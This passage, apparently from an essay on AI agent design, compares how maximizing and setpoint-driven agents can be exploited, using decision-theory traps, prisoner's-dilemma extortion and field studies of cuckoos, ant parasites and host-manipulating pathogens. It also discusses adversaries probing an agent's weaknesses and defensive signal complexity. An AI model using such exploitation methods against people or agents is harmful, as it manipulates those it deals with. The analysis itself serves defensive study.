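Each bet is favourable. Bet 2, for example, loses $4 half the time and wins $9 a quarter of the time, for an average gain of $0.25. Yet an agent that takes every bet is certain to lose $1. If tails first comes up on toss 2, the agent wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3. For each toss later that tails first comes up, the win and the loss move down one row, and the loss is still $1 larger than the win.

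An agent that stops after four bets has a 7-in-8 chance of losing $1, a 1-in-16 chance of winning $45 and a 1-in-16 chance of breaking even, for an average gain of $1.94. Each further bet makes the big win larger but less likely, and if the bets never end, the agent cannot win on any toss.

An agent that has no use for more than $50 avoids the trap by declining bet 5, which has a 1 in 16 chance of losing $46 and a 1 in 32 chance of winning $93. Only $50 of the win counts for this agent, so the average loss of $2.88 outweighs the average gain of $1.56. *Trust in Bayes*, a post about McGee's argument, notes that the trap only requires the agent's utility to keep rising without limit, so that there is always a prize big enough for the next bet. The utility needn't be proportional to money or ever be infinite.

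Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a trap that takes only two trades. A lottery ticket, A, pays $1, $2, $4 and so on, with chances that shrink slowly enough to make its expected value infinite. The organizers offer to replace it with ticket B for a cent. Whatever A turns out to be worth, B has a 3-in-7 chance of being worth twice as much and a 4-in-7 chance of being worth half as much, except that B is worth $2 if A is worth $1. On average B is worth at least

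3/7 × 2 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 8/7

times as much as A, so the agent pays. The organizers then offer another ticket for B on the same terms, and the agent pays another cent. The new ticket is A. The odds are symmetrical, so each ticket looks better than the other to an agent that compares them in this way. This maximizer has gone round in a circle like the tea drinker. With a ceiling on what money is worth to the agent, the reasoning fails, because a ticket already at the ceiling can't gain from the swap.

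Arntzenius and colleagues would ban unbounded utilities only as a last resort. They argue that agents can escape such puzzles by applying decision theory carefully, and that the ability to commit to a plan in advance can protect an agent from sure losses when it faces infinitely many decisions. Gustafsson also argues that foresight protects expected-utility maximizers from infinite series of trades, but considers only prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, so the argument doesn't cover the lottery tickets.

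Nobody is likely to run either scheme against a real AI system. *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* (Lopez-Wild) points out that McGee's bets need stakes that exceed any fixed limit, and real gamblers have finite cash. The lottery has the same problem, since no organizer could cover every prize. Pascal's mugger is a more practical threat because he doesn't have to be able to pay.

### Extortion

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Press and Dyson (2012) show in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that when the same players meet repeatedly, one of them can force an unequal split.

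The extorter looks only at the previous round. With an extortion factor of 3, it cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only the extorter did, 7/26 if only the victim did, and 0 if both defected. Press and Dyson prove that, whatever the victim does, the long-run average scores then satisfy

extorter's score − 1 = 3 × (victim's score − 1)

The victim can raise its score only by raising the extorter's three times as much, and it does best by always cooperating. The extorter then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. The victim averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 points, while the extorter averages (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11, or about 3.73. With an honest partner, the victim could have averaged 3 points a round, so the victim's exploitability is at least 1.09.

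Press and Dyson also simulated victims that repeatedly made small changes to improve their own scores against an extorter with an extortion factor of 5. In every run, the victim ended up giving the extorter the highest possible score. They write that the extorter doesn't need to adjust its strategy once it has set it.

An opponent can refuse to give in to extortion. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, describe "unbending" strategies, against which an extorter does worse the more it demands. One example always cooperates after both players cooperate, but only 30% of the time after the other player alone defects. It cooperates 80% of the time after it alone defects and 20% of the time after both defect. In the long run, its average payoff falls short of 3 points by twice as much as the extorter's does. The table compares this strategy with a victim that always cooperates.

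| Extortion factor | Scores against a victim that always cooperates (extorter, victim) | Scores against the unbending player (extorter, unbending player) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a fair demand) | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.11, 1.22 |

At an extortion factor of 3, refusing leaves the player 0.51 points a round worse off than giving in, and leaves the extorter 1.53 worse off. If the extorter then lowers its demand to a fair one, the player gets 1.09 more a round than it would by submitting, so it recovers the losses from a hundred rounds of resistance in about 47 rounds. If the extorter never changes its strategy, the player loses 0.51 a round for as long as the player resists. In experiments, people often refuse to cooperate fully with extorters, though extorters score higher against people who know they are playing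 a computer.

A setpoint doesn't provide this kind of resistance. A homeostatic agent that needs 1.5 points a round can stop cooperating once it gets them, which limits the extorter to 2.5. But one that needs 2.5 points can never reach its target, so it cooperates fully and gets 1.91, the same as the maximizer. To do better, either agent needs a rule for rejecting unfair terms.

How many extorters an agent will meet depends on whom the extorters play. Two extorters who play each other get only 1 point each, so extortion does badly as it spreads through a single population. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, find that extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, find that generous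 strategies come to dominate in all but the smallest populations. But Hilbe and colleagues (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, show that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, such as hosts and the organisms that live inside them. People who attack AI agents for a living are closer to a separate population, since they seldom have to play against each other.

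### Whether a maximizer would foresee the attack

Pascal's mugger can exploit a maximizer even if it takes any manipulation into account, as the critic in the LessWrong thread held a truly unbounded maximizer would. Pascal already believes that the mugger is almost certainly lying, and Pascal's arithmetic is correct. A cleverer Pascal might assign a lower probability to the mugger keeping the promise, but the mugger can promise more to compensate, unless that probability falls as the promise grows.

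How well a maximizer does against an extorter depends on whether it predicts the extorter correctly. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the victim considers refusing for the first 100, then giving in if the extorter hasn't changed its demand. Refusing would lose the victim about 51 points. If the extorter then switched to a fair demand, the victim would gain about 982 points over the remaining 900 rounds, so refusing is worthwhile if the chance of a switch is above about 5%. An extorter that can make the chance look like 4% gets full cooperation from the first round. This works more reliably on victims that maximize more faithfully.

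An extorter that foresees the plan can also wait. Holding out loses it about 153 points compared with getting its way at once, but from then on it earns 0.73 points more per round than under a fair split, or about 655 over the rest of the game. The victim would do better if it could convince the extorter that it will never give in, but this requires a commitment that a homeostatic agent could make just as well.

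The critic's reply therefore assumes that the maximizer has a correct model of its adversary, which is the point in dispute. Even a perfect model wouldn't guarantee a good result for the designer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyse an agent that knows exactly how its environment works but has an objective that only approximates what its designer wants. They prove that under certain conditions this agent will do catastrophically worse than one acting at random, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. Their proof also covers objectives with an upper limit, so an agent that perfectly minimized a badly chosen D would be no safer.

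These results all assume a known objective, but nobody can simply read the objective off a trained AI system. Theory can't determine whether such a system values its thousandth coin as much as its first, how quickly its trust falls as promises grow, or how it responds to an extorter it has never met. It also can't show how hard it is to find a mistake in a particular system's model of the world. Go programs maximize their chance of winning and play far better than people, yet some have lost to opponents that steered them into positions the programs misjudged.

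## Field experiments on how cuckoo chicks control their hosts' feeding

Researchers can't directly observe a parent bird's objective either, but they can change what it sees and hears at the nest and count how often it brings food. Many of these experiments study the hosts of brood parasites, animals such as cuckoos that leave their young for another species to raise.

### The feeding loop

A reed warbler returning to its nest sees the chicks' open mouths, called gapes, and hears their calls. Kilner, Noble and Davies found in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation* (1999) that the parents combine the two signals to decide how often to bring food. They bring more when the total gape area is larger and the calling is faster. Food makes the chicks less hungry, so they beg less and the parents slow down. This loop regulates the chicks' hunger, but the parents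 cannot sense that hunger directly and have to judge it from the begging.

Begging is an imprecise signal of hunger even when no parasite is involved. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, filmed 24 wild broods of spotless starlings and tested other chicks in a laboratory 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. A chick's posture and calls together reduced the uncertainty about how long it had gone without food by less than 5%. Begging reliably separated very hungry chicks from well-fed ones, but it was a poor guide to the hunger of those in between. If warblers learn as little from their own chicks' begging as starlings do, they have no precise standard for detecting a false signal.

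### A chick that sounds like a brood

Once a common cuckoo chick has emptied a reed warbler's nest, it has to get the warbler parents to feed it as if the nest were still full. *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?* (Kilner and Davies, 1999) found that the chick grows like a brood of four warblers.

Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) first tested whether a cuckoo chick's size was enough to explain how much food its hosts bring it. They replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a cuckoo chick. The warblers brought it significantly less food than they brought a cuckoo chick, and about as much as they brought a single chick of their own.

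The calls were very different, however. A lone warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a blackbird or thrush chick about once, and a whole warbler brood 3.6 times. A single cuckoo chick calls 5.6 times a second. Davies, Kilner and Noble therefore put a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick. When it played the calls of a cuckoo or of a warbler brood, the warblers fed the chick as often as they would have fed a cuckoo. To test whether any extra noise would have this effect, the researchers also played recordings at ordinary warbler nests. The calls of a cuckoo or a brood raised the feeding rate, but those of one warbler chick made no difference.

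It may seem odd that the cuckoo calls faster than the brood it imitates. Kilner and colleagues' explanation is that the cuckoo has only one gape to show, and the rapid calling makes up for it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a cuckoo's gape counts for as much as two warbler gapes, and that one more call per second counts for as much as one more gape. The totals are then

four warblers: 4 + 3.6 = 7.6

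one cuckoo: 2 + 5.6 = 7.6

A parent that adds begging signals together can be misled by whichever signal is easiest to exaggerate. Comparing the signals would give it reason to be suspicious, because a cuckoo chick makes more than five calls per second per gape, while a brood of four makes about one.

Sounding like a brood also works better than sounding like one desperately hungry chick. Four chicks can use far more food than one, and parents gain nothing by bringing a single chick more than it can use.

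Warbler chicks could presumably call faster too. The most likely reason they don't is that a chick in a brood of four would make all the extra effort but share the extra food with three others. A cuckoo chick eats everything its calling brings in. Calling may also take less energy for the cuckoo, since it begs in a squat posture while other chicks stretch their necks to compete. The signal is therefore reliable enough among warblers, and trusting it harms the parents only when the sender is a parasite.

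Kilner and Davies found that a cuckoo chick, like other chicks, begs more when it is hungrier. Feeding it therefore still reduces its begging, and the parents settle at a feeding rate that suits a cuckoo, much as the thermostat with ice on its sensor settles at too high a temperature. Begging that stayed at full strength however much the chick ate would be a worse attack.

### Real gapes and false ones

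Biologists often supposed that the bright red inside of a cuckoo chick's mouth was a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated signal that triggers a stronger response than the natural one. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, tested this by reddening the mouths of host chicks. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave the red-mouthed chicks no more food than the others. These parents evidently don't use redness as a signal, so exaggerating it doesn't help.

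The Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chick makes up for its single gape in a different way. It has a yellow patch of bare skin on each wing, very close in colour to the inside of its mouth. According to *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (2005), the chick raises and shakes a wing almost every time a parent delivers food, and parents sometimes tried to put the food on the patch. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, treat the patches as imitation gapes. When they painted the patches black, the chicks received less food, as Live Science's *Murder and Deceit* reports. The patches don't look much like mouths to a person, but the nest is fairly dark.

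The patch may even be more effective than a real mouth. In *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011) modelled how the colours look to a bird. They found that the patch stands out more than the gapes of the host's own chicks and reflects more ultraviolet light, which birds can see and people can't. They did not test whether hosts respond to the exaggerated colour. Earlier experiments on gape colour had not taken bird vision into account, so the idea of a supernormal gape may be worth testing again.

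Extra gapes seem to have a limited effect. In *Equivocal Responses of Feeding Parents to Experimental Brood Sizes* (Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues, 2016), researchers added chicks to some nests of a hawk-cuckoo host and removed them from others. Parents brought less food to the smaller broods but no more than usual to the larger ones. This may be partly because chicks in the larger broods didn't beg any harder. Another possibility is that parents decide early on how much to feed a brood, using its original size as a reference. In that case, a hawk-cuckoo can use false gapes to recover the food it lost by emptying the nest, but not to get much more.

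### Calls fitted to the host

*Cuckoo adaptations* (Davies, 2011) divides the cuckoo's methods into "trickery", which gets it past the host's defences, and "tuning", which fits the accepted chick to the way the host feeds its young. Hosts evolve defences against trickery, but they might not always do so against tuning. Fast calling is a form of tuning, and some cuckoos can adjust their tuning to a different host.

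Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, usually lays its eggs in fairy-wren nests. In *Socially Acquired Host-Specific Mimicry and the Evolution of Host Races* (2008), researchers moved cuckoo eggs into the nests of a less common host, the buff-rumped thornbill. All the chicks began with the fairy-wren type of call. The calls of those in thornbill nests then became more variable and soon resembled the calls of young thornbills.

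The researchers concluded that the foster parents had shaped the calls. Presumably a thornbill responds better to some of the chick's calls than to others, and the chick repeats the ones that work. Other birds can learn this way. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* (ten Cate, 2021) describes experiments in which budgerigars got food whenever their call came close to a target they never heard, and their calls moved towards that target.

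A bronze-cuckoo chick tries out variations and learns from the host's responses which ones work. It can therefore exploit its host without the kind of list of weaknesses that the critic on LessWrong says an adversary can make for a homeostatic agent. Giving each agent different triggers would stop an adversary that relies on a fixed list, but not one that can experiment on each agent for long enough.

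The evidence for Levaillant's cuckoo, an African species, is weaker. This cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of babblers, which live in groups and keep feeding the young cuckoo for several weeks after it leaves the nest. Redondo, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa*, measured 2,552 sounds from young cuckoos and young hosts and trained a statistical classifier on the hosts' calls. They then tested it on the short calls that cuckoos make between feeds. The classifier assigned 91% of these calls from cuckoos raised by brown babblers, the main host in West Africa, to brown babblers.

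However, the classifier also assigned to brown babblers 94% of the short calls from cuckoos raised by blackcap babblers, and 90% of those from a cuckoo with arrow-marked babblers. These figures are consistent with cuckoos sharing a single call across different hosts, one that happens to suit the most common host. Redondo and colleagues consider that the cuckoos may have evolved a general call that works on several kinds of babbler. The best sign of flexibility is one cuckoo with blackcap babblers that made a distinctive mewing call. The classifier matched 46% of these mewing calls to its host's calls between feeds. The recordings cover few birds, and nobody tested whether a matching call brings in more food. In the videos, babblers mostly seemed to ignore the begging, and a few attacked the cuckoo.

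### Barn swallows that fed less

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* that cuckoo begging calls made barn swallows bring less food, though they had expected the calls to make them bring more. This suggests that the calls don't work on every parent that adjusts its feeding to its chicks' begging. Common cuckoos occasionally parasitize barn swallows in China, and the chicks can survive in swallow nests until they fly.

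The researchers worked in a nature reserve in north-eastern China where the cuckoo's main host is the Oriental reed warbler. Of 373 warbler nests there, 62 contained a cuckoo. An earlier survey found no cuckoos in 349 swallow nests, though the researchers later found about one case a year nearby. They fixed a loudspeaker within 30 cm of each swallow nest, left the swallows' own chicks in place, and filmed the parents for an hour at a time. The speaker was silent for the first hour. In the other hours it played, in random order, the calls of swallow chicks, of cuckoo chicks raised by warblers or, in 2023 only, of a cuckoo chick raised by swallows. The experiment covered 17 nests in 2019, 28 in 2021 and up to 48 in 2023.

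The table gives the results for all three years together. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of playback had no effect.

| Comparison | Males' feeding visits | Females' feeding visits |
|---|---|---|
| Warbler-raised cuckoos against silence | Fewer (p < 0.001) | Fewer (p = 0.037) |
| Warbler-raised cuckoos against swallow chicks | Fewer (p < 0.001) | Fewer (p = 0.013) |
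| Swallow-raised cuckoo against silence | Fewer (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Swallow-raised cuckoo against swallow chicks | Fewer (p = 0.020) | No significant difference |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the cuckoo's call is specific to its usual hosts and can even deter an unusual host. They suggest, without testing either idea, that males are more sensitive to the calls because the brain regions for song are larger in male songbirds, and that females may have made up for some of the food their mates stopped bringing.

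The result for the swallow-raised cuckoo is less secure than the one for the warbler-raised cuckoos, because the researchers used a mobile phone recording of a single chick at all 45 nests in that part of the experiment. That chick was about 20 days old, while the warbler-raised cuckoos were 12 days old. The swallows may have been responding to something peculiar to that chick, to its age or to the recording. The warbler-raised cuckoos came from ten nests, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

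The calls also differed in volume, averaging 65.8 decibels at 2.5 metres from the speaker for the swallows, 62.3 for the warbler-raised cuckoos and 59.5 for the swallow-raised cuckoo. If louder begging brings more food, this puts the cuckoo calls at a disadvantage against the swallow calls, but it can't explain why males also fed less than they did in silence. The order of the recordings might explain some of that, since the silent hour always came first, although the statistical models included the order.

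A more serious reason for doubt is that females fed no more often when the speaker played the calls of swallow chicks, their own species, than when it was silent. For males, the two conditions differed when the researchers combined all three years, but not when they analysed 2023 and the earlier years separately. Perhaps parents with a nest full of growing chicks were already bringing all they could catch, so no recording could have raised their feeding rate. That would explain why the cuckoo calls did not increase feeding, but not why feeding fell.

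Despite the swallow result, begging calls can work on species that the parasite doesn't use as hosts. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment in which common cuckoo calls increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, an American species that common cuckoos don't parasitize. In another, the calls of a shiny cowbird chick had the same effect on great tits, which are not among its hosts. Whether an attack transfers from one host to another seems to depend on the particular pair of species. Having a feeding loop therefore doesn't make a bird exploitable by every loud chick, and the same false signal can raise feeding in one species and lower it in another.

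### Calls that draw the host off the nest

A female cuckoo has to lay her egg without the nest's owners interfering, and she may do this by triggering a different loop, the one that keeps the warbler itself safe. Her rapid, bubbling call sounds a little like that of a sparrowhawk, which eats small birds. York and Davies proposed in 2017 that the call makes warblers watch for a hawk instead of checking their eggs.

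Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, tested the call on Oriental reed warblers at two Chinese wetlands. Cuckoos had parasitized about 15% of nests at Yongnian. At Zhalong, they had parasitized 13% in one year and 65.5% in the next. The researchers waited until a warbler had settled on its eggs, then played one of four calls for two minutes from a speaker about a metre away. The table shows how many birds left the nest.

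| Call | Left the nest at Yongnian | Left the nest at Zhalong |
|---|---|---|
| Female cuckoo | 10 of 21 | 9 of 23 |
| Sparrowhawk | 9 of 20 | 4 of 22 |
| Male cuckoo | 3 of 19 | 2 of 22 |
| Dove | 2 of 20 | 2 of 22 |

At both sites, the female cuckoo's call drove off significantly more warblers than the male's or the dove's. The sparrowhawk's call did so only at Yongnian. Because the female cuckoo's call worked at a site where the hawk's didn't, it is hard to explain as an imitation of the hawk's. The two calls also look quite different on a sound chart. Wang and colleagues doubt that the warblers mistake the cuckoo for a hawk. They suspect that the rapid rhythm is alarming in itself, and mention an unpublished trial in which warblers didn't respond to a slowed-down version.

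This may not be a trick. Female cuckoos also destroy nests that don't suit them, so a warbler that hears one might leave to defend its nest by attacking the cuckoo or leading it away. The cameras pointed at the nest, so the footage doesn't show what the bird left to do. The two-minute playback was also long. York and Davies played the call for about three seconds, and their warblers became watchful without fleeing. Wang and colleagues used only two recordings of each type of call, so the results may partly reflect the particular birds recorded.

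If the call does work by causing alarm, it exploits a sensible rule. A warbler that ignores a real hawk may die, while one that reacts to a false alarm leaves its eggs unattended for a few minutes, so it should react even to a poor imitation. Having several needs, which Pihlakas would count as a safeguard, does not protect the warbler here, because an adversary can trigger its urgent need for safety to make it neglect its eggs.

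### The cost to the host

Playback experiments give good evidence of cause and effect because the same parents, at the same nest, hear one recording and then another. A consistent change in their behaviour must come from the sound or from something that varies with it, such as its volume. But each recording lasts minutes or hours, while how exploitable a bird is depends on how many young it raises in its life.

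Begging may account for only a small part of that loss. A common cuckoo chick throws out the host's eggs or young before it is calling at full speed, so the parents would lose them even if it begged feebly. The calling adds work for the parents, but the limits of the loop seem to help them, at least from hour to hour. Reed warblers feed a cuckoo at most about as often as a brood of their own. Van Oosten, who filmed meadow pipits in the Dutch dunes from 2019 to 2021, found that cuckoo chicks received fewer feeds per hour on average than pipit broods did. However, reed warblers feed a cuckoo for longer than they would feed their own young, and the extra days might prevent a second brood or leave the parents in worse condition for the winter. To find out, researchers would have to follow marked birds for years and compare those that raised a cuckoo with those that merely lost a brood.

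Playback experiments can't show that a maximizing bird would do better, either. A warbler that worked without limit to raise as many young as possible would also feed what sounded like four hungry chicks in its nest, unless it could tell they weren't its own.

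## Studies of parasites that imitate a host's colony or body signals

Some ants, like some birds, feed another species' young. The alcon blue, a European butterfly, lays its eggs on marsh gentians. When the caterpillar leaves the plant, a foraging *Myrmica* ant carries it home. According to *Host plant use drives genetic differentiation in syntopic populations of Maculinea alcon*, the workers then feed it in preference to their own brood. Other parasites live inside the host and imitate or alter the chemical signals that regulate its body.

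### Ant colonies

Ants tell nestmates from strangers mainly by smell, using a mixture of waxy hydrocarbons on the body surface. Each *Myrmica* species has its own mixture, and a colony's larvae have much the same one as its workers, so a caterpillar with roughly the right mixture can pass for a larva. To measure the resemblance, researchers rinse the hydrocarbons off caterpillars and ants with a solvent and compare the amounts of each compound. *Host specificity pattern and chemical deception in a social parasite of ants* (2019) used caterpillars of a close relative of the alcon blue, collected within six hours of leaving the plant and before they had met any ants, so they couldn't have acquired any resemblance in the nest.

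Nash, Als and colleagues (2008) studied alcon blue butterflies and two of their host ants, *Myrmica rubra* and *Myrmica ruginodis*, in *A mosaic of chemical coevolution in a large blue butterfly*. The more closely the caterpillars' surface chemistry matched the ants', the more easily they exploited the colony. Even a rough match therefore helps the butterfly, and a closer one helps more, so its disguise can evolve in small steps.

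Only *M. rubra* seems to be evolving resistance. Discover's *Evolutionary arms race turns ants into babysitters for Alcon blue butterflies* reports that parasitized populations of this ant smelled significantly different from one another, while populations that never met the butterfly smelled much the same. This is expected if each parasitized population changed its scent in a different way. Queens of *M. ruginodis* travel further and often mate with males from butterfly-free areas, and these males' genes dilute any resistance. National Geographic's edition of the same article adds that Nash found at least one site where *M. rubra* smelled very different but had no contact with alcon blues. Nash infers from the present pattern of scents that these ants may have won their arms race.

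Getting into the nest seems to be the hardest part for the parasite. *Host Ant Change of a Socially Parasitic Butterfly (Phengaris alcon)* (2020) describes caterpillars that survived for several weeks with an ant species other than their original host. Some died, but far fewer than usually die when their first hosts adopt them.

Once inside a colony, a parasite can also signal a high rank. In 2009, Barbero and colleagues reported that large blues, the group that includes the alcon blue, imitate the sounds of ant queens. The parasitic ant *Myrmica karavajevi* uses both scent and sound. *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms* (2021) reports that when researchers disturbed nests, host workers rescued the parasite's pupae first, even before those of their own future queens. Ants normally rescue their young in order of importance to the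 colony, so the parasite benefits from its hosts' priorities, much as a female cuckoo may benefit when her call alarms a warbler into leaving its eggs.

One parasite can make a colony more vulnerable to another. Csata and colleagues (2017) found that *Myrmica* workers infected with a fungus had a different chemical profile and were less aggressive towards ants from other nests. Infected colonies were also more likely to adopt parasitic butterfly larvae.

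A parasitic queen can turn a colony's defences against the colony. A study published in *Current Biology* in November 2025 describes how parasitic *Lasius* queens enter a host nest and spray the resident queen with abdominal fluid, probably formic acid. The workers then kill their own mother, and the intruder takes her place. The colony is then almost fully exploited, because the workers spend the rest of their lives raising the parasite's offspring. The parasite uses some fluid and takes the risk of entering the nest, but the attack requires little else. More aggressive workers might keep the intruder out, but they would also help her by attacking their own queen if she got in.

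### A false signal to stop

An immune response also has to end, or it would damage the body it protects. A protein called TGF-beta is one of the signals that calm it. Johnston and colleagues reported in 2017 that a worm living in the intestines of mice makes a protein that activates the receptors for TGF-beta. Immune cells respond to the worm's protein as they would to TGF-beta, which calms the immune response while the worm is still there.

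The worm's protein can imitate TGF-beta despite having a quite different structure, because it only has to fit the same receptors. Later work showed that it also attaches to CD44, a molecule found on many immune cells, and that this strengthens its effect on those cells.

A cuckoo chick signals a need to get food, whereas the worm signals that a need has passed so that the host stops attacking it. Stopping at a setpoint limits how much a host loses to a false signal of need, but it doesn't protect the host from a false signal that the need has passed, because the parasite benefits when the host stops. The loss then depends on how much damage the parasite can do while the host is inactive. An agent that never considered its work finished would be harder to fool in this way, but an immune system built like that would attack its own body.

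### Serotonin in crustaceans and dopamine in rats

Some parasites change their host's behaviour by altering its brain chemistry. *Invisible Designers* (Del Giudice, 2019) reviews these attacks and discusses how nervous systems might have evolved to resist them.

Gammarids are small, shrimp-like crustaceans, and some of the worms that infect them can reproduce only inside a bird. An infected gammarid swims towards light, and when something disturbs the water, it rises to the surface and clings to a solid object, where birds can easily catch it. The worms cause this by raising the level of serotonin, a chemical that nerve cells use as a signal. When researchers injected serotonin into gammarids, the animals showed all the same symptoms, so the worms need to control only one signal to produce them.

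*Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, needs to get from a rat into a cat. Infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats and may even find it attractive. The parasite releases an enzyme that makes nerve cells produce more dopamine, a chemical signal, but raising dopamine in rodents doesn't reproduce the symptoms. If anything, it makes the animals more cautious. Del Giudice suggests that *Toxoplasma* may rely on a combination of signals, including testosterone and vasopressin, or on the timing of their release. Alternatively, the rat's brain may detect a sudden rise in dopamine and counteract it.

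The contrast fits Del Giudice's view that larger brains can support better protection, but it is weak evidence for it because the signals and parasites differ as well as the hosts. More importantly, *Toxoplasma* does manipulate rats, even though their more complicated chemistry was enough to stop the researchers' simple attack.

Del Giudice also argues that a big enough brain might "outcompute" a parasite, and notes that nobody has shown that any parasite evolved to control human behaviour in a complex way. The rabies virus is an awkward exception because it produces coordinated symptoms in people, including agitation, heavy salivation and an aversion to water, although these probably evolved to spread the virus among other animals. A virus does no computing, so an attacker evidently doesn't need to be cleverer than its host if evolution has already found a method that works.

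### Four ways to protect internal signals

Del Giudice divides the possible defences into four kinds: restricting access to the brain, making attacks use more of the attacker's resources, making signals more complex, and making the brain able to work despite an attack. The mechanisms in the examples below exist, but Del Giudice acknowledges it is mostly conjecture that parasites drove their evolution.

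The clearest example of restricted access is the blood-brain barrier, a layer of cells that keeps many microbes out of the brain and pumps out some chemicals, including dopamine. It protects against ordinary infections and poisons as well, so it needn't have evolved to prevent manipulation. It also has to let immune cells through. The parasite that causes sleeping sickness triggers the release of signals that help these cells cross, and may enter by the same route.

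A host could make itself harder to manipulate by making its receptors less sensitive. If they needed ten times as much of a chemical to respond, host and parasite would both have to make ten times as much, but this would take a far larger share of a small parasite's energy. Consistent with this, most known parasites, including *Toxoplasma*, get the host to make the chemical instead of making it themselves. The jewel wasp, which does inject dopamine straight into a cockroach's brain, is nearly as large as the cockroach. But the idea that hosts lowered their sensitivity for this reason is speculative and hard to test, because a defence that worked perfectly would have ended direct attacks, and hosts might then have lost it to save energy.

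A complex signal is harder to forge. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, normal egg-laying depends on serotonin and a second chemical together, so a parasite would have to supply both to control egg-laying. Many hormones work in pulses, and a steady supply can have the opposite effect. For example, a constant level of the hormone that normally stimulates the sex glands shuts them down. Del Giudice's most speculative suggestion is that each animal might use a slightly different chemical code, much as some birds lay eggs with individual markings. Such variation would look almost the same as random errors in development.

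Robustness limits the damage once an attack has succeeded. *C. elegans* uses three types of temperature-sensing nerve cell to avoid heat, and can still do so after losing one type. This redundancy would help as much against injury as against a parasite.

### How long it takes to break a complex code

Chastain, Antia and Bergstrom (2012) model complexity as a defence against parasites in *Defensive complexity and the phylogenetic conservation of immune control*. In the model, a host controls its response with two internal signals. A parasite can raise or lower each signal or leave it alone, but parasites can only evolve the changes that help them through mutation and natural selection.

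In the simple version, each correct change helps the parasite, so it can evolve the attack one step at a time, as the alcon blue can with its scent. In the complex version, changing only one signal harms the parasite, and it gains only if both change correctly. Parasites with half the attack therefore tend to die out before evolving the other half.

*Defensive complexity in antagonistic coevolution* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, gives estimates of how long this takes. If N is the number of parasites, μ is the chance of each necessary mutation and δ is the disadvantage of having only one of them, then for small populations

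simple code: 1 / (μ√N) generations

complex code: e^((N − 1)δ) / μ generations

With 100 parasites, a mutation chance of 1 in 100,000 and a disadvantage of 5%, the simple code lasts about 10,000 generations and the complex one about 14 million.

A very large parasite population can remove the complex code's advantage. If the finished attack gives a parasite a 10% advantage, then in a population above about 640 million, some offspring will have both mutations at once almost immediately. In principle, parasites could then break the complex code faster than the simple one.

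The host can respond by adding signals. Chastain and colleagues prove that there is a control system in which the parasite gains only by changing every signal. They also prove that the time needed to break this system grows exponentially with the number of signals, while the system's complexity grows only linearly. If each signal has a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing in any one offspring, two will change together in one offspring in a million, and five in one in a quadrillion.

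The proof shows that such a system is possible, not that any animal has one. As evidence that animals do, Chastain and colleagues point out that many of the signals that coordinate immune responses are similar in mice and humans, although other parts of the immune system have evolved quickly. They argue that a code doesn't need to change if parasites can't break it. A simpler explanation is that so many cells depend on these signals that most changes would do harm. Del Giudice treats the stability of brain chemicals and hormones as an advantage for parasites, because it gives them time to develop specialized attacks. Stability therefore can't count as evidence of a good defence without independent evidence that parasites have tried to break the code and failed.

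The delay also depends on the attacker not knowing how the system works. A parasite that evolves by trial and error suffers for every incomplete attempt, but an attacker with a plan of the system could change all the signals at once. Complexity therefore makes the LessWrong critic's list of weaknesses harder to compile, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who already has the list.

### Backup parts

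Salathé and Soyer (2008), in *Parasites lead to evolution of robustness against gene loss*, simulated 1,000 hosts and 1,000 parasites over 2,000 generations. Each host had a network of proteins that turned an incoming signal into a response. The network began with four proteins and could evolve to have up to ten. Each parasite disabled one protein, and hosts did best if their response stayed the same as the original network's. The hosts were therefore homeostatic in a loose sense, but the simulation compared different ways of building such hosts and did not compare them with maximizing ones.

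In successful runs, the hosts evolved networks that could lose a protein with much less harm. The table shows the average change in fitness after removing one protein from networks that evolved under different conditions. The maximum fitness is 1, so a change of −0.99 means almost complete failure.

| Conditions during evolution | Average change in fitness after losing one protein |
|---|---|
| Parasites that evolved with the hosts | −0.35 |
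| A toxin that switched to a new protein every 50 generations | −0.40 |
| A required response that changed every 50 generations | −0.85 |
| Ordinary mutations only | −0.99 |

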